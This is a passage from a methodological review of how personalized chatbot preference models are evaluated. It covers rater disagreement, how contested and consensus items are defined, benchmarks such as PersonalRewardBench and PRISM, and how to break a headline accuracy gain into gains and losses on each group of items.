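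To avoid this, the evaluator should sort each test comparison using only the other raters' votes. The model that always predicts A then scores 70% in both groups. The majority predictor loses its perfect score too. The other two raters both choose A 49% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time, so when they agree, the tested rater agrees with them this often:

(0.49 × 0.7 + 0.09 × 0.3) ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) = 64%

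Using the tested vote to identify unanimous items is especially harmful when testing a personalized model. Nobody dissents on those items, so the model is wrong every time it predicts dissent. The evaluator will conclude that personalization reduces accuracy on consensus items, even if the model has correctly identified people with unusual tastes. Leaving out the tested vote keeps those people's dissenting choices in the consensus group, so the model can be scored as correct when it predicts them.

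The same item can therefore count as consensus for one rater and contested for another. After a 2 to 1 vote, the item counts as consensus when the dissenter is tested, because the other two raters agree. When either of those two is tested, the remaining votes are split 1 to 1, so the item counts as contested.

The majority-vote figures from Dong and colleagues appear to include each user's own vote. On TL;DR, the shares of unanimous, 4 to 1 and 3 to 2 items imply that raters match the majority 85% of the time on average, which is within the reported range of 81% to 87%. Leaving out each rater's own vote and breaking ties at random lowers the figure to about 77%. The best shared model's accuracy is probably between 77% and 85%, so the dataset may have more room for personalization than the 85% figure implies.

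### Causes of disagreement

Even an accurate count of votes doesn't show why people disagreed. Zhang and colleagues developed ten categories of cause from 100 disputed pairs in each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of them then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed with one another moderately well. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
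|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: what the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

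Disagreements about style are the most promising for personalization. Someone who prefers short answers about gifts may well prefer short answers about cooking, so a model can learn the preference from one topic and apply it to another. Aesthetic taste probably transfers less well. One disputed prompt is a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and a rater's choice between two such recipes may not help much in predicting which limericks they would like.

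When a task is underspecified, raters may prefer different responses because they interpret the request differently. For example, one prompt asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the chatbot describes itself as a server, while in the other it displays a command prompt and waits for input. A user's past choices would help the chatbot choose an interpretation if that user usually wants the same one. If the user wants different interpretations for different requests, it would be better for the chatbot to ask.

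Many disagreements about refusals reflect people's values. For example, raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government. Such views may be stable enough for a model to predict, but a developer might still decide that a safety rule should override them. Experts have such disagreements too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated responses about mental health, and only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and the paper attributes this to their different clinical frameworks. With only three experts, the effect of a framework is hard to separate from one person's habits.

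Rater errors are the least useful cause of disagreement for personalization. A model that learns which raters often overlook factual mistakes will score higher, but a chatbot that used its predictions to choose answers would serve those raters worse.

Some disagreement also disappears when people look more carefully. Gooding and Mansoor report that researchers on the original TL;DR project agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons. Social pressure may explain part of this increase, but the increase suggests that many of the original votes did not reflect firm preferences.

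Other disagreements come from indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how raters read pairs of responses and found that raters who went back and forth between the two at least twice disagreed with others more often. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's judgment may also change with the conditions they work under.

A broader taxonomy in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the causes of disagreement into features of the data, the task and the rater. It also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. The two are hard to separate in practice. *NUTMEG* (2025) points out that standard methods for estimating raters' competence treat the consensus as correct, so they can mistake a minority with a different view for careless raters. It introduces a method that reduces noise while preserving genuine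 disagreement.

Removing a few bad raters wouldn't solve the problem either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's judgments varied within a theme, compared with random answers. Most raters were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied continuously across raters, with no separate cluster of bad ones. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that major public preference datasets keep only one label per item. This makes it hard to tell minority views from mistakes.

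### Who did the rating

The amount of disagreement also depends on who the raters are. For example, crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of MultiPref items. *Whose Gold?* finds a similar rate of 8.5% on MT-Bench, another collection of chatbot comparisons. Switching rater groups changed the majority label on 23.6% of MultiPref items and 30.5% of MT-Bench items, though not always to the opposite winner.

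Some of these changes would happen by chance even if the groups did not differ, because MultiPref has only two raters from each group per item. If every rater has a 70% chance of choosing A, the two groups will choose opposite winners on about a quarter of the items where the two raters within each group agree.

If the raters are too similar, they may agree on an item that would divide the model's users. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of ambiguous videos, notes that its annotators, who were all Spanish, university-educated and affiliated with a university, may share a sense of what counts as abnormal. The 2,296 raters in *Artificial Hivemind* were more varied, but all spoke English as their first language, and about 85% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

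Recruiting more people from the same group doesn't fix this. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users are students who all prefer A, and 40% are retired people who all prefer B. Twenty-five student raters will vote 25 to 0, so the item will appear to have no headroom, although its true headroom is 40 points. A personalized model that correctly predicts B for retired users will get no credit, because the test includes no retired users.

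Differences between groups can be small. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose which of two actions was preferable in everyday situations, with ten raters per situation. Raters chose actions that showed a given trait at similar rates across age groups, genders and the other demographic groups recorded. But most raters were in the United States and the United Kingdom, and two groups can have the same average while disagreeing about many individual situations.

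## Finding contested items when each item has only one rater

Most live chat data has only one vote per item, so there is no other vote to compare it with. *Whose Gold?* leaves PRISM out of its comparison of rater groups because no two PRISM participants rated the same item.

When each item has only one rater, researchers have to guess which items are contested, usually with the help of language models. Alternatively, they can create disagreement by simulating users with different tastes or by writing responses to suit one particular person.

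### How PersonalRewardBench selects its items

For PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark made from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, Ryan and colleagues guessed which items were contested. They first kept only users with at least five pairs, because a model has to learn from some of a user's choices and be tested on others.

Ryan and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, decide whether each query and its responses left room for personal preference, which essentially meant whether two reasonable people could disagree about which response was better. The filter rejects requests with a single correct answer and pairs in which a response is factually wrong, so it should remove most consensus items. They labeled 100 examples by hand to tune it, which raised its accuracy by their own standard from 77% to 83%, still leaving about one decision in six wrong.

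Finally, five language models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B) picked a response from each remaining pair. Each model judged the pair in both orders, which gave ten judgments per pair. The main text describes the surviving pairs as ones with high disagreement, but the rule in the appendix removes a pair only if all five judges agree, so a single dissenting judge is enough to keep it.

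| Data remaining | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Pairs rated as personalizable | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which the judges did not all agree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

Judges can disagree for reasons unrelated to taste, such as the order in which they see the responses. *Whose Gold?* tried three other models as judges on MultiPref, and swapping the order of the responses reversed their choices on 24% to 45% of items. If all ten judgments must match for a pair to count as agreed, a single reversal keeps the pair in the benchmark. If five judges each reversed independently on 24% of pairs, about 75% of pairs would have at least one reversal. Real judges probably reverse on many of the same pairs, which would lower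 that figure, but order effects could still explain a good part of the apparent disagreement.

Ryan and colleagues also leave unclear what happens when the judges agree with one another but not with the user. They describe the removed pairs as ones on which the judges were 100% accurate, but they also want to remove pairs where the user picked a nonsensical answer, which the judges would get wrong.

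Suppose the judges agree on 60 of 100 pairs, and the users made the same choice as the judges on 50 of these and the opposite choice on ten. If the filter drops only the 50, it keeps ten pairs that any shared model that chooses like the judges will get wrong. This makes shared models look worse than they are, because the filter uses the same user choices that the models have to predict. Dropping all 60 avoids this.

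### Shared and personalized models on the selected items

Ryan and colleagues tested three existing personalization methods on the benchmark. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) uses a user's past choices as examples to predict the next one. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) compresses the past choices into a list of numbers, which the reward model uses as an extra input. The Pluralistic Alignment Framework (PAL) represents each user as a mixture of a few typical users.

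For comparison, they trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the same kind of data and prompted untrained language models to pick a response. They also trained versions of the Bradley-Terry model that read their written descriptions of users, called personas, sometimes with examples of a user's choices. These are the results across Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, although VPL and PAL ran only on the two smaller ones:

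| Model | Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | none | 54% to 57% | 52% to 54% |
| GPO, VPL and PAL | past choices | 54% to 61% | 54% to 58% |
| Fine-tuned shared model | none | 68% to 71% | 62% to 64% |
| Fine-tuned model with personas | persona, sometimes with examples | 67% to 72% | 61% to 64% |

At each model size, the shared model beat the best of the three personalized methods by 8 to 13 points on Chatbot Arena and by 3 to 8 points on PRISM. This is surprising on a benchmark of supposedly contested items, but the shared models had far more training data. They were trained on the unfiltered datasets, with 23,025 training entries for Chatbot Arena and 43,532 for PRISM. The personalized methods need several choices from each user, so they were trained on the filtered data, which has only 23 training users for Chatbot Arena and 280 for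 PRISM. At the average number of pairs per user, that is roughly 235 and 6,500 pairs.

The shared model's lead was larger on the dataset where it had a larger advantage in training data. We would expect this if the amount of data explained much of the lead, but two datasets are too few to confirm it.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with and without personas is fairer, because both versions learn from the same choices. Adding personas changed accuracy by −2.5 to +1.4 points, within the confidence intervals of about ±5 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.7 on PRISM. However, only 18% of the Chatbot Arena training entries had a persona, since most users had made too few choices to base one on. The intervals also describe each model's accuracy separately. Because both models were tested on the same choices, a paired test using only those where their predictions differ could detect a smaller gain.

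A newer personalized model does beat a shared model of the same size. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to infer what a user cares about, write matching scoring criteria, and grade both responses against them. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for the fine-tuned shared model.

Some of this gain could come from writing out criteria before grading, which might help even without information about the user. Zhang, Lin and colleagues don't report a version with the same training but no user information. They do report that averaging eight scores based on the user's own history gave 73.6% on Chatbot Arena and 65.8% on PRISM, while averaging eight based on similar users' histories gave 66.9% and 57.7%.

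The model therefore uses information specific to the individual, so at least some of the items are contested. But the differences of 7 and 8 points probably overstate the gain from personalization, because another person's history can make the model perform worse than it would with no history. On PRISM, the version with similar users' histories scored well below the shared model.

### Hard items and contested items

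The shared models' accuracy limits how contested the selected items can be. A shared model can at best match the majority, so an accuracy of 71% means the average minority share is at most about 29%, allowing for error in the accuracy figure. For PRISM, the best shared accuracy is 64%, so the limit is about 36%.

These limits apply to people who would write the prompts. A shared model receives the prompt as input, and a question about a Python bug reveals something about the person asking it. A random group of raters might disagree more.

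Even so, many of the items seem to have a better answer that the judges missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not a judge in the filter, scored 68% on Chatbot Arena without any information about the user. Ryan and colleagues caution that its training may have included the public Chatbot Arena data. If it didn't, many of the pairs on which weaker models disagreed were hard rather than contested, because a stronger model could predict the majority's choice.

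On PRISM, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 57%, about the same as GPT-4o-mini. PRISM focuses on values and controversial topics, so more of its pairs may be contested, but raters choosing at random between similar responses would produce the same result. The fine-tuned shared models still reached 62% to 64%, so even on PRISM a shared model can learn something that the untrained judges lack.

The filter also lowers the scores of the judges that took part in it. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B helped select the pairs, and Ryan and colleagues then tested both models on the pairs that remained. The filter had removed the pairs on which these models agreed with all the other judges, probably the ones they were most likely to get right. The two models' scores of 54% to 60% are therefore poor evidence that predicting these users' choices requires personal information.

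Adding more model judges might not help much. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested how well eight untrained language models predicted human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses. Their majority vote was less accurate than a single small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on human preferences. The human choices followed a pattern that a shared model could learn, but the untrained judges' vote didn't recover it.

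Judges can also agree on items that divide people. The shared models in *Diverging Preferences* were nearly as decisive on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Language models may share one group's tastes. In *Whose Gold?*, all three judges sided with crowdworkers more often than with experts when the two groups' majority labels differed. A filter that requires the judges to disagree would remove such pairs whenever all the judges leaned the same way.

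Some evidence supports using models to predict human disagreement. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared language models with three human annotators on questions that allowed the answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models chose this answer more often on the dimensions of legal philosophy where people also hesitated. But identifying broad topics that make people hesitate is much easier than identifying which pairs of responses will divide them, and hesitation alone creates no headroom for personalization.

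An evaluator could test the filter without collecting new ratings. MultiPref already has four human votes per pair, so the evaluator could run the five judges on it and check whether people disagree more often on the pairs where the judges disagree than on other pairs.

The result might not carry over to Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and testing this directly would require new votes. An evaluator could draw 200 pairs that split the judges and 200 on which they agreed, and have ten people rate each pair. If people disagree much more on the pairs that split the judges, the filter finds disagreement among people. If they disagree about equally on both sets, it mostly finds pairs that are difficult for models. Asking some raters again a week later would show how much of the disagreement is stable. The raters should resemble the original users, since someone who has never programmed may have no real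 preference between two explanations of a software error.

### Choosing controversial prompts

Another approach is to pick prompts on which people are likely to disagree. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, selected 2,262 PRISM prompts that they describe as inherently controversial. They needed several ratings of each pair of responses, which PRISM doesn't have, so they had GPT-4o simulate PRISM participants based on the participants' self-descriptions. Fifty simulated users judged each pair, making about 110,000 choices in total.

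A controversial prompt doesn't guarantee a contested item, because people might still agree on which response is better. Shenfeld and colleagues made each pair by taking a response from PRISM and having a language model revise it for a randomly chosen user. Some revisions adapt the response to that user's taste, but others may just make it clearer or more accurate, which nearly everyone would prefer.

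Fifty votes per pair are enough to identify which pairs divide the simulated users, but real people might not divide in the same way. The instructions told GPT-4o to focus on which response was better for the user described, not on which was better in general. A real person weighs general quality and personal taste together, so these instructions could produce disagreement on items where people would agree. Shenfeld and colleagues call for a large dataset in which several people rate the same pairs.

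### Keeping only pairs that divide simulated users

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced VPL in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They built contested test sets for it from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses scored separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user judges responses by only one of these scores and always prefers the higher-scoring response.

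The simplest version, UF-P-2, has one user who wants helpfulness and another who wants honesty. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the two agreed or were undecided. A shared model can satisfy only one of them on each remaining pair, so its accuracy can't exceed 50% if both users are tested equally often. Their shared models scored 47% and 50%, and VPL scored 75% and 76%. Because the selection of pairs guarantees that a shared model will do poorly, its low score isn't evidence of how often real users disagree.

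UF-P-4 has four users, one for each score, and leaves out only pairs on which all four agree. *CoPL* (2025), which tests another personalized method on this version, notes that the remaining set is larger and more varied. If all four users have a preference, the best possible shared model gets 75% on a 3 to 1 pair and 50% on a 2 to 2 pair. The actual shared model scored 53% and VPL scored 61%. VPL's 8-point lead might disappear against a better shared model, depending on how many pairs are split 3 to 1.

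A smaller dataset from the same paper shows how much the selection of pairs affects the result. In Pets, two simulated users rank cats, dogs, birds and rabbits. They agree about the best and worst pet but put the middle two in opposite orders. Poddar and colleagues tested their models on the full dataset and on a version with only the pairs that divide the users:

| Test set | Shared model | VPL | Gain |
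|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, contested pairs only | 63.3% | 100% | 36.7 points |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% | 5.1 points |

The gain is about seven times as large on the contested pairs. If the shared model makes all its mistakes on contested pairs and does equally well on them in both tests, about 14% of the full dataset is contested. A reader who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate how much VPL improves predictions for these two users.

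### Pairs built from one person's criteria

*Personalized RewardBench*, a different benchmark from PersonalRewardBench, contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of what the user wants from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that follows the list and another that deliberately avoids it. The two responses are meant to be equally good in general and differ only on the user's criteria.

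Human raters found the responses close but not equal in general quality. On a scale of 1 to 5, responses that followed the criteria averaged 4.89 to 4.99 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The others averaged 4.30 to 4.72 and scored lower on all three qualities in all three subject areas. The averages were much further apart on the personal criteria, at about 4.9 and 1.5.

This helps explain why a model with no user information can get up to 76% right. *Personalized RewardBench* attributes such results to overlap between personal criteria and what most people want. In one example, a user with a problem at work wants advice on talking to a supervisor. One response encourages a structured conversation, while the other turns to narrow technical matters. Most people in that situation would probably prefer the first.

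Writing style also partly predicts which response is right. A simple classifier that saw only how often each response used common words such as "the" and "of" picked the right one 61% to 65% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that style is not a reliable shortcut, but it is well above the 50% expected by chance. But rewording all the responses barely changed the accuracy of six reward models, so those models seem to rely mostly on content.

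The larger problem is that the benchmark provides no evidence that anyone would prefer the rejected response. Gemini wrote it to disappoint one user, not to please another. If most people would reject it too, the item is a consensus item. The benchmark's oracle, a model that receives the user's list of criteria, scores nearly perfectly, but this only shows that it can tell which response follows the list.

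An evaluator could check for real disagreement by writing a response for each of two users who asked similar questions, then having both users judge the pair. If each prefers the response written for them, the item is contested. If both prefer the same response, the item isn't contested, even though each response follows one user's criteria.

### Losses that these tests can't detect

A test made only of contested items, such as P-SOUPS or UF-P-2, can't show whether a model has become worse on items where people agree. For example, a model that learns that a user likes confident answers might start to favor confident answers with factual errors, and its UF-P-2 score would not show this.

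Contested items can also hide the damage from wrong information about a user. When Poddar and colleagues made the past choices that VPL used to identify each user useless by flipping half of them, VPL still performed about as well as the shared model. But even random guessing would match the best shared model on evenly split items, while on unanimous items it could score 50 points lower.

In one test, Poddar and colleagues trained VPL on a dataset in which all users had the same preferences, and it performed as well as the shared model. But when all users agree, information about the user doesn't help predict preferences, so training doesn't teach the model to rely on it. Errors on consensus items are more likely when the model also trains on contested items, because it may learn to adjust its predictions to the user and then do so where users agree. Pets partly tests this because it mixes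 both kinds of item. VPL got every pair right, but comparing four kinds of pet is much simpler than judging chatbot responses.

The pairs that Ryan and colleagues removed could provide a more realistic test. Their second filter dropped about 6,200 Chatbot Arena pairs and 25,900 PRISM pairs as unsuitable for personalization, including a request to sort seven numbers. Many of these pairs come from people who are still in the benchmark, so an evaluator could give a personalized model the same information about those people as in the benchmark and compare its accuracy on the removed pairs with a shared model's. The evaluator would first have to check the correct answers on a sample, because a single user's choice doesn't show whether other people would agree.

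## Running the split comparison and reading the result

When several people have rated each test item, an evaluator can calculate how much of a personalized model's gain over a baseline comes from contested items and how much from consensus items. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on choices the evaluator makes before testing either model.

### Setting up the test

The evaluator first chooses a measure of disagreement and the cut-offs between strata, which are groups of items with similar levels of disagreement. The minority share is a good default measure. The evaluator sorts each test comparison using only the other raters' votes, so the number of raters limits the possible cut-offs. MultiPref has four raters per item, and the remaining three votes can split only 3 to 0 or 2 to 1, which allows two strata. With ten raters, the remaining nine votes allow minority shares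 of 0%, 11%, 22%, 33% and 44%. The evaluator should record the cut-offs before scoring any model.

All votes on a test item should stay out of the training data, including those of other raters. Otherwise both models can memorize the majority's choice, which makes consensus items look easier than they would be for a chatbot judging new responses. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 collections of rated texts and kept at least one rating of every text in the training data. That suits its task of filling in missing ratings, but a preference model usually has to judge responses that nobody has rated.

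The shared model should learn from the same comparisons as the personalized one, but without the information about users. Training only the personalized model and hiding the user information at test time can overstate the benefit of personalization. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tried both methods with a language model that sorts news articles into 15 categories and is also given six articles from the user's history. The history appeared to add 4.8 points of accuracy when they hid it at test time, but only 2.3 points when they compared the personalized model with one trained without any histories. The personalized model had come to rely on the histories, so hiding them made it less accurate than a model trained without them.

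When a personalized model learns from examples in the prompt instead of from training, the evaluator can keep the rest of the prompt the same and change only whose examples it contains. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, using language models that predict how an expert will score a business idea. The personalized version's prompt contained examples scored by that expert, and the shared version's contained examples scored by other experts.

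Both models then judge the same comparisons. It is worth checking that the scoring program reads their answers correctly. In the news test, a faulty program lowered one model's measured accuracy by 4.5 points, almost twice the real gain from user histories.

Suppose the test has 1,000 comparisons, and the results look like this:

| Stratum | Comparisons | Shared model | Personalized model | Gain |
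|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 700 | 90% | 88% | −2 points |
| Contested | 300 | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| All | 1,000 | 81.0% | 82.6% | +1.6 points |

Strata with few comparisons give imprecise results. For example, if the two models make different predictions on 90 of the 300 contested comparisons, the 10-point gain has a standard error of about 3 points.

With more than two strata, the evaluator can plot the gain in each one against its average minority share. If the model has learned individual tastes, the gain should be near zero where everyone agrees and rise as the minority share grows. The evaluator can also draw a diagonal line where the gain equals the minority share, which is the most that personalization could add to the best possible shared model. If there are enough raters to estimate the minority share well, a point clearly above this line means that the shared model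 in the comparison did worse than the best possible one.

### Splitting up the headline gain

The overall, or headline, gain is a weighted average of the gains in the strata:

headline gain = sum over strata of (share of items in the stratum × gain in the stratum)

In the example, contested items contribute 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 points and consensus items contribute 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4 points, which add up to 1.6. The personalized model gets 30 more contested comparisons right and 14 fewer consensus ones.

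The formula works for any way of dividing the items. Romanova and colleagues separated the 850 test articles whose category appeared in the user's history from the 755 whose category did not. The history seemed to add 9.7 points on the familiar categories and subtract 0.7 points on the others. Weighted by each group's share of the test, these effects are +5.1 and −0.3 points, which add up to the 4.8-point gain over the version with hidden histories.

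The headline gain can change a lot when the mix of items changes, even if the models stay the same. If 90% of the items in real use are consensus items, the example becomes a loss of 0.8 points, because 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. On a benchmark made only of contested items, the same two models would show a gain of 10 points. The gains and losses cancel out at this consensus share:

break-even consensus share = contested gain ÷ (contested gain + consensus loss) = 10 ÷ (10 + 2) ≈ 83%

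An evaluator therefore needs to know how common consensus items are in real use. In MultiPref, 61% of pairs count as undisputed under one definition and 89% under a stricter definition of disagreement. The break-even share lies between these figures. But the evaluator can't combine a share from one definition with gains from another, because changing the definition moves items between strata, which would change the gains of 10 and −2 points. The calculation also assumes that consensus items in real use are about as hard as those in the test.

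Accuracy weights all mistakes equally. If mistakes on consensus items do more harm, such as when the model now picks a response with a factual error, the evaluator can give them more weight. In the example, contested items add 3.0 points and consensus items subtract 1.4, so the net benefit disappears once a consensus mistake counts slightly more than twice as much as a contested one.

### Four patterns and what they mean

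Very different results can produce the same headline gain. With 70% consensus items, the first three rows here all come to about 1.6 points:

| Pattern | Gain on consensus items | Gain on contested items | Headline gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain only on contested items | 0 | +5.3 | +1.6 |
| Equal gain everywhere | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Gain on contested items, loss on consensus items | −2 | +10 | +1.6 |
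| No gain anywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A gain only on contested items is what we would expect from a model that has learned people's tastes and predicts the majority's choice when it has little evidence of dissent. However, the model might just be better at predicting the majority's choice on close items. Suppose the contested items have an average minority share of 32%, so that no shared model can score above 68%. A personalized model that improves from 60% to 65.3% might not be using any information about individual users. One that reaches 70% has exceeded the limit for shared models, so it is probably using real differences between users.

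An equal gain on contested and consensus items suggests that the personalized system is a better model in general. Such a system often has advantages over the shared one besides personalization, such as more examples in the prompt.

One way to check whether a gain is personal is to give the personalized model another user's information. Any gain that remains isn't specific to the original user. *Less Is Personal* (2026), which studies how to write short user profiles, replaced each profile with one from another user with similar content. An index of output quality fell only from 100.0 to 99.1, which suggests that most of the benefit was general. But the profile's effect on the likelihood of the reference text fell by about 40%, so how much of the benefit appears personal depends partly on the measure.

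The result also depends on whose information the evaluator swaps in. In the news test, replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. That drop overstates the value of the user's own history, because a random user's articles are usually about other topics. The drop was 3.6 points with a similar user's history, and 0.9 points with a history assembled from several other users' articles to match the original's categories and content. For users not in the training data, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

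Using the wrong history can also be worse than using none. With a random user's history, the news model scored 7.9 points below the model trained without histories, so much of the 10.1-point drop may come from misleading information.

Even a meaningless profile can affect a model's judgments. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator that was not given the user's profile preferred the response written without one in 62.5% of comparisons. When the evaluator was given the profile, this fell to 54.8%. A scrambled profile produced 43% of that shift, so much of the apparent benefit of personalization did not come from matching the response to the user.

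When a model gains on contested items and loses on consensus items, it has probably learned something about its users but also applies it where they agree. In the example, using the personalized model for contested items and the shared model for the rest would give 84.0%, compared with 82.6% for the personalized model alone. A working chatbot has no votes, though, so it would have to guess which items are contested. The evaluator should also read the consensus items that only the personalized model gets wrong. Some may involve minor style differences, but others may be shared-answer items on which the model now favors a false or unsafe response.

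If personalization improves accuracy on neither contested nor consensus items, the users may not differ in a stable way, or the model may have too few of their past choices to learn from. The model may also not be using the user information, which the evaluator can test by substituting another user's information and checking whether the predictions change. If they change but accuracy doesn't improve, the model is inferring the wrong preferences from that information. Testing the same method on simulated users with clearly opposed tastes can show whether it can learn differences between users at all.

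### Ways to get a misleading pattern

An evaluator can create a false pattern by choosing strata according to a model's mistakes. Suppose the evaluator calls an item "hard" if the shared model gets it wrong and "easy" otherwise. The shared model then scores 0% on hard items and 100% on easy ones, so another model's score can only be the same or higher on hard items and the same or lower on easy ones. If both models are 81% accurate overall and the second gets right 40% of the items the shared model gets wrong, the second will score 40 points higher on hard items and about 9 points lower on easy ones. This looks like personalization that helps on contested items and hurts on consensus items, but the models are equally accurate and neither needs to use any information about users.

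*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found a related problem in tests that keep only items that are difficult for an AI model. This filtering can change how other models rank, and it can make the test unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

Using the tested label to define the strata has a similar effect. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave language models examples of a rater's past judgments and had them predict whether the rater would prefer response A, response B or stay neutral. They then looked at the judgments that differed from the majority label of three raters, including the rater being predicted. These made up 20% of judgments in a test of harmlessness and 23% in a test of helpfulness. Predicting the majority label scores zero on these judgments by definition, while the personalized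 models got 37% and 36% right, respectively.

He et al. describe this accuracy as unattainable from group-level information, but guessing at random among the three options would get 33% right. On the other judgments, predicting the majority label is always right by definition, while the paper's overall accuracies imply that the personalized models scored about 52% and 58%. The split therefore favors personalization in one stratum and majority prediction in the other.

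The same paper has better evidence that the models learned something personal. They were 2.8 and 4.4 points more accurate with examples from the right rater than with examples from other raters. The helpfulness figure probably overstates the benefit, though, because the models were less accurate with other raters' examples than with no examples.

Moving the cut-offs after seeing the results is harder to detect. If the gain looks unimpressive with a 30% cut-off, an evaluator can try 20% and 40% and report whichever looks best. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) shows how much this kind of selection can inflate a score. The group of eight AI personas that best judged which stories are similar scored 82.0% on the 200 items used to select it but only 70.5% on new items, about the same as a simple majority vote of all the personas.

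There are far fewer possible cut-offs than groups of eight, so the distortion should be smaller. An evaluator who wants to try different cut-offs can still choose them on one half of the items and report the gains on the other half. Lowmanstone and colleagues take a similar precaution by reporting the two hypotheses they set out to test separately from the analyses they added later.

Contested and consensus items may also differ in topic or difficulty. If many contested items are about politics and many consensus items are about arithmetic, a gain on contested items might only show that the model has learned users' political views. Topic mattered a lot in the news test, where almost all of the apparent gain came from articles in categories that the user's history covered. If users' histories mostly cover contested topics, the gain will rise with disagreement even if disagreement doesn't cause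 it.

The business ideas show how hard it can be to separate the two. For each of six qualities, Hirota and colleagues measured how much a model's choice of the better half of the ideas overlapped with an expert's. Personalization increased the overlap from 46% to 62% for technical validity but reduced it from 68% to 56% for innovativeness. Experts agreed fairly well about innovativeness and hardly at all about technical validity, so both results are what we would expect if disagreement determined the gain.

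Market size fits less well, because personalization increased the overlap by 18 points even though the experts in one of the three fields agreed about market size more than about any other quality. The experts answered a different question for each quality, and six qualities are too few to separate the effect of the question from the effect of disagreement. A better comparison would use contested and consensus items on the same topic, with responses of similar length, so that the main difference between the strata is how much people disagree.

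### Grouping users instead of items

Many papers group users instead of items, which shows who benefits from personalization but not on which items. In the worked example, suppose every user has the same mix of 70% consensus and 30% contested items, and the models are equally accurate for everyone. Any group of users then shows a gain of 1.6 points, which hides the 2-point loss on consensus items. Grouping by item can also hide differences between users. The 10-point gain on contested items could be an average of 20 points for half of the users and zero for the other half.

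Grouping by user helps check whether a model serves people with unusual tastes. *PAFO* (2026) takes simulated users from PersonalLLM and treats the 15% whose preferences least often match the majority's as a minority group. In another test on PersonalLLM, Dong and colleagues found that a separate model for the user who most often disagreed with the majority captured that user's preferences, while a personalized model trained on all users captured them only partly.

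An average that weights every group equally can still hide a group the model serves badly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues sorted PRISM users into groups with between 18 and 930 test comparisons. P-GenRM, their personalized model, scored 65.2% averaged over groups and 65.3% averaged over comparisons. The close match suggests the model isn't much better for large groups than for small ones, but two small groups could still have very different accuracies that cancel out.

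Users who are hard to predict may still gain a lot from personalization. Lowmanstone et al. found larger prediction errors for raters who disagreed with others more often. He et al. found the same pattern, with correlations between disagreement and accuracy of −0.46 for harmlessness and −0.68 for helpfulness. Neither result shows that personalization helps these raters less, because a shared model might do even worse for them. To measure the gain, an evaluator has to subtract the shared model's accuracy from the personalized model's accuracy for each group.

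*PEARL*, a paper about adapting to users whose preferences change, shows how easy it is to misread results for groups of users. Its method, also called PEARL, chooses which of several chatbot responses to show a user. It tracks its recent prediction errors for each user, and when they are large, it tries more of the responses it is unsure about. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) tested the method on PRISM by inverting the ratings of half the users after the initial training, so that those users' favorite responses became their least favorite. They compared it with a method called Greedy, which also learns from new ratings but always picks the response with the highest predicted rating.

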